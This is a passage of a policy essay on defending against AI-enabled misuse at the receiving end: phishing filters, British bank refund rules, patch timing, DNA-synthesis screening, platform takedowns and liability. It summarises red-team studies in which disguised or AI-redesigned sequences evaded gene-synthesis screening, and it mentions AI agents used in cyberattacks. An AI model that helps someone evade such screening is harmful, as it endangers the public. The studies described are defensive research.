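Mailbox providers can use language models too. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (Heiding and colleagues, 2026) also tested models as detectors, and the best recognised well over 90 per cent of phishing emails with few false alarms. Reading a million emails of 500 tokens each with GPT-6 Luna would cost about $50, a third of the cost of writing a million short ones. The provider must also check legitimate mail, but it can reserve the model for messages that a cheaper filter can't classify with confidence.

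### The victim's bank

A scam earns nothing until the victim pays. Merchants' banks were a chokepoint for pill shops, which sold openly by card. Scammers more often persuade people to send a transfer, and the victim's own bank then has a chance to stop it. In Britain it works roughly like this:

1. The customer enters a name and account number, and the bank asks the receiving bank whether they match.
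2. The bank compares the payment with the customer's habits. A large first payment to a new recipient is a warning sign.
3. If the payment looks suspicious, the bank questions the customer or holds the money. Since October 2024 it may take up to 72 extra hours to investigate.
4. The receiving bank looks for *mule accounts*, which take in money from strangers and pass it on at once, and freezes them.

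These checks apply no matter who wrote the scammer's messages. A hundred victims of one fraud may each have talked to a different invented person, but their money may end up in the same few accounts.

For years British banks had limited financial reason to look for scams. Customers who were tricked into approving a transfer often bore the loss, and the bank that had opened the scammer's account usually lost nothing. Since 7 October 2024 banks have had to refund most victims up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. A bank can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent or took part in the fraud. American law mainly protects people whose money a thief moves without permission, and doesn't cover most people who are tricked into sending it themselves.

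The British rule covers transfers within the country, so it does little for someone who buys cryptocurrency and sends it. It would also have missed the dating-app studio, whose customers bought in-app coins and so looked to their banks like people paying for an app.

### Finding holes faster than owners fill them

When someone reports a flaw in a program, its *maintainers*, the company or volunteers who look after the code, confirm it, write a fix and publish an update. One fix can protect millions of computers, much as one filter rule protects millions of inboxes, but each computer's owner has to install the update.

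In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reports a marked increase in attacks by AI agents since September, but concludes that good practice can prevent "nearly everything the NCSC has seen" (quoted in Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The attackers had taken software that companies use to test their own defences and connected it to cheap open models or illegally resold API access. They exploited only familiar kinds of weakness but found them sooner, such as a forgotten key that might have gone unnoticed for years. They also made enough noise for defenders to detect them easily.

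Other evidence suggests that owners are falling behind. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that most servers use, had fixed more than 1,000 flaws in a month. An organisation that installs updates monthly leaves each fix waiting about fifteen days on average. Attackers could exploit that delay, since a downloadable model has already turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks for about $1,000. On 1 December, a week after its reassuring post, the NCSC reported that two models had solved the hardest hacking test AISI had built, which contained no planted flaw. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the NCSC's advice as exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing fixes within hours.

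These findings are compatible. The NCSC's November conclusion is about attacks that had already happened, and an attacker who can still get in with a forgotten key doesn't need a newly found flaw. Early that month, British officials were seeing a surge in discovered flaws without a matching rise in exploitation. The NCSC's conclusion is also based on detected attacks, so it is weaker evidence about undetected ones.

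Good practice includes installing updates, and the time allowed for that is shrinking. A bank with a night shift may install them within hours. For equipment that is slow to update, such as old hospital scanners, the NCSC's advice helps only if the owner can take the machine off the internet.

### Screening DNA orders

Someone who wants to turn a model's advice into a virus will often need to order DNA. A gene-synthesis company, which makes DNA to a customer's specification, can then intervene:

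1. It checks that the customer exists and has a plausible reason to want the material.
2. Software compares short stretches of the ordered sequence with the genes of dangerous organisms and toxins.
3. A biologist reviews the matches, many of which are false alarms, because harmless organisms share genes with dangerous ones.
4. The company ships the order, asks for more evidence, or refuses and may tell the authorities.

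Kevin Esvelt's group at MIT tested companies' screening in 2023, with the FBI's knowledge, by ordering fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 of them. The researchers used simple disguises, such as splitting the sequence and attaching harmless DNA, and 36 of the companies shipped. The fragments were harmless by themselves and legal to sell, so the result shows weak screening rather than lawbreaking.

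A team led by Microsoft researchers tested the screening software more directly. They used AI protein-design tools to create more than 70,000 digital variants of 72 dangerous proteins, such as toxins. The variants were meant to keep the original proteins' function but be harder for the software to recognise. Some of the programs missed many of them. After their makers updated them, the programs caught an average of 97 per cent of the variants most likely to work.

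A spam filter that scored 97 per cent would be respectable, and user complaints would soon help to improve it. A gene-synthesis company has no such stream of complaints. It also sees only its own orders, so it can't tell whether a customer bought the missing fragments from a competitor. Some laboratories now own machines that make short pieces of DNA, so they don't have to order them.

### Platforms and websites

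Influence campaigns reach people on social media, where the platform can see far more than a reader can. It can look for accounts that sign up together, share devices or post on the same schedule, find others linked to them, and remove the whole network at once. OpenAI could see users requesting political comments in batches, but only the platform could see which accounts posted them and whether anyone replied. Removing one account at a time works badly, because the operator can learn what to change from the accounts that remain.

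Social media platforms have less reason than mailbox providers to look hard for abuse. Fake accounts add activity, and some buy advertising. Reuters reported in November 2025, citing internal documents, that Meta had projected that about 10 per cent of its 2024 revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods, and that it banned advertisers only when it was at least 95 per cent certain of fraud. Meta called the revenue estimate rough and too inclusive. The documents concern scams, not propaganda, but a company that hesitates to turn away fraudulent advertisers has even less to gain from searching for political comments that bring in no advertising money.

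Ordinary websites also get visits from AI agents that fill in forms or buy things for their users. *Web Bot Auth*, a proposed standard, would let legitimate agents identify themselves, much as DKIM lets mail servers do.

1. The company that runs the agent publishes a public key at a fixed address on its own website.
2. The agent signs each request with the matching private key, and adds an expiry time and a pointer to the public key.
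3. The website it visits fetches the key and checks the signature, then admits the agent, limits it or turns it away.

OpenAI adopted the method for its ChatGPT agent in 2025. As with DKIM, a valid signature shows who runs the agent but not whether its user is honest. A website can still use the signature to keep a record for each company and complain to the right one.

Gmail can require authentication from every bulk sender because they all run mail servers, but a website can't require signatures from every visitor because most are people using browsers. AkiraBot pretended to be one of those people. Signatures mainly help honest agents avoid the CAPTCHAs and limits that websites impose on strangers. Spam in a contact form directly harms the website's owner, but an owner such as a bakery has no security staff. Companies such as Cloudflare, which check traffic for millions of sites, are in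 a position much closer to Gmail's.

### How much to leave to the receiving end

Narayanan and Kapoor would give most of the work to defenders like these. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they build on their earlier point that a model rarely has enough context to recognise misuse. A provider could give the model more context, such as the user's personal data, but that would break the security rule of granting each program only the access it needs and create a new store of data for attackers to steal.

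They also object to restricting who can have powerful models. A country that relies on such restrictions has no second line of defence if the weights leak or a jailbreak works. Restrictions could also keep strong models from defenders, who need them too. Google, for instance, has added language models to the tools that look for flaws in open-source programs by feeding them unusual input. Educated Guesswork's *AI security policy* reaches a similar conclusion because open models are spreading, and sophisticated users can switch to one whenever a hosted model refuses them.

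The case for placing defences where the harm arrives is convincing for phishing, as mail filters show. For hacking, it depends on timing. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that automated flaw-finding tends to favour defenders, who can search their own systems first. According to Martin, the NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to help attackers more in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on. Both views could be right at different times. If so, delaying the release of a hacking model by a few months would be more useful than Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in their essay.

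The argument for placing defences where the harm arrives is weakest when nobody there can stop it, as when classmates share a fake nude image. An elderly person who has fallen in love with someone who doesn't exist may override every warning from the bank. In such cases, the AI tool's maker, or whoever sells access to it, may be the last party able to prevent the harm rather than just limit it.

Trial and error also can't improve defences against some harms. Gmail's filter became good by making millions of mistakes and finding out within hours, but a society can't learn to stop engineered viruses that way. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that measures against ordinary bioterrorism, such as restricting dangerous materials, also work against AI-assisted bioterrorism. The same is true of DNA screening. But they also cite the long-standing complaint that governments spend far too little on preventing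 pandemics. That is a good reason to spend more, but it doesn't justify relying on defences that haven't been built yet.

For biology it makes sense to use both model safeguards and DNA screening. If a provider's safeguards stop 90 per cent of would-be weapon makers and screening stops 90 per cent of the rest, one in a hundred gets through, compared with one in ten under either defence alone. This assumes that the two fail independently, but a model that helps someone redesign a toxin to pass screening would make them fail together. Providers should therefore be especially strict about requests for help evading screening, which few honest customers need. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that model safeguards deter casual abusers, so part of the disagreement is over how many dangerous people are casual abusers.

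### Who pays for a miss

Each of these defenders will spend money on prevention only if it loses money by failing. If a precaution costs *c* and prevents losses of *R*, a company that bears a share *s* of those losses gains from it when

*s* × *R* > *c*

Suppose a fraud check costs a bank £1 million a year and prevents £5 million of scams. Under the old British practice, a bank that refunded nobody had no financial reason to buy the check. If the bank has to refund half the losses, the check saves it £2.5 million in refunds.

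| Defender | What it can see | Who bears most of the loss when it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox provider | Mail to all its users | The user; the provider may lose customers |
| British bank | Payments through its own accounts | The sending and receiving banks, up to £85,000 |
| Software maintainer | Flaws that people find or report | Whoever runs the software |
| Gene-synthesis company | Its own orders | The public |
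| Social media platform | All its accounts | Its users and the public |
| Website owner | Its own visitors | The owner |

Mailbox providers seldom refund anyone, but they fight spam because users notice it at once and blame the provider. Propaganda doesn't put the same pressure on platforms, because readers who believe it don't complain. Narayanan and Kapoor draw a similar contrast between cars and social media. People can usually trace a crash to a fault in the car, and the maker's reputation suffers immediately, while researchers still dispute what recommendation algorithms do to their users. The European Union tries to create that pressure with fines of up to 6 per cent of a platform's worldwide turnover.

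Liability works well for banks because they can measure each loss, afford to refund it and do something to prevent the next one. It works very badly for volunteer maintainers, who would probably stop giving away code if a court could make them pay for a hospital's outage. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts the main duty to supply security updates on companies that sell products containing the code. Its rules for nonprofit maintainers are lighter and carry no fines.

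For gene synthesis, liability comes too late. A company worth £100 million can't pay for an epidemic that costs £100 billion, so even if a court held it fully responsible, *s* would be at most a thousandth. Governments would do better to require screening in advance and have inspectors place disguised test orders, as brand owners did with pill shops. In 2024 the United States took a milder course, telling researchers with federal grants to buy only from companies that screen. Buyers with private money could ignore this requirement, and the next administration ordered it rewritten in 2025.

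Companies that sell AI models could also be held liable for abuse. Narayanan and Kapoor see two problems with liability for AI in general, because it is difficult to prove what caused a harm and liability could discourage useful technology. Both problems are serious for phishing. The victim seldom knows which model wrote the email, and a company that had to pay for every scam might block its model from writing any message that asks someone to click a link. A narrower duty would avoid most of this. If a bank, mailbox provider or security company sent credible evidence of abuse, as SentinelOne did with AkiraBot's keys, the model company would have a few days to investigate, and would be liable for later harm from that account if it did nothing.
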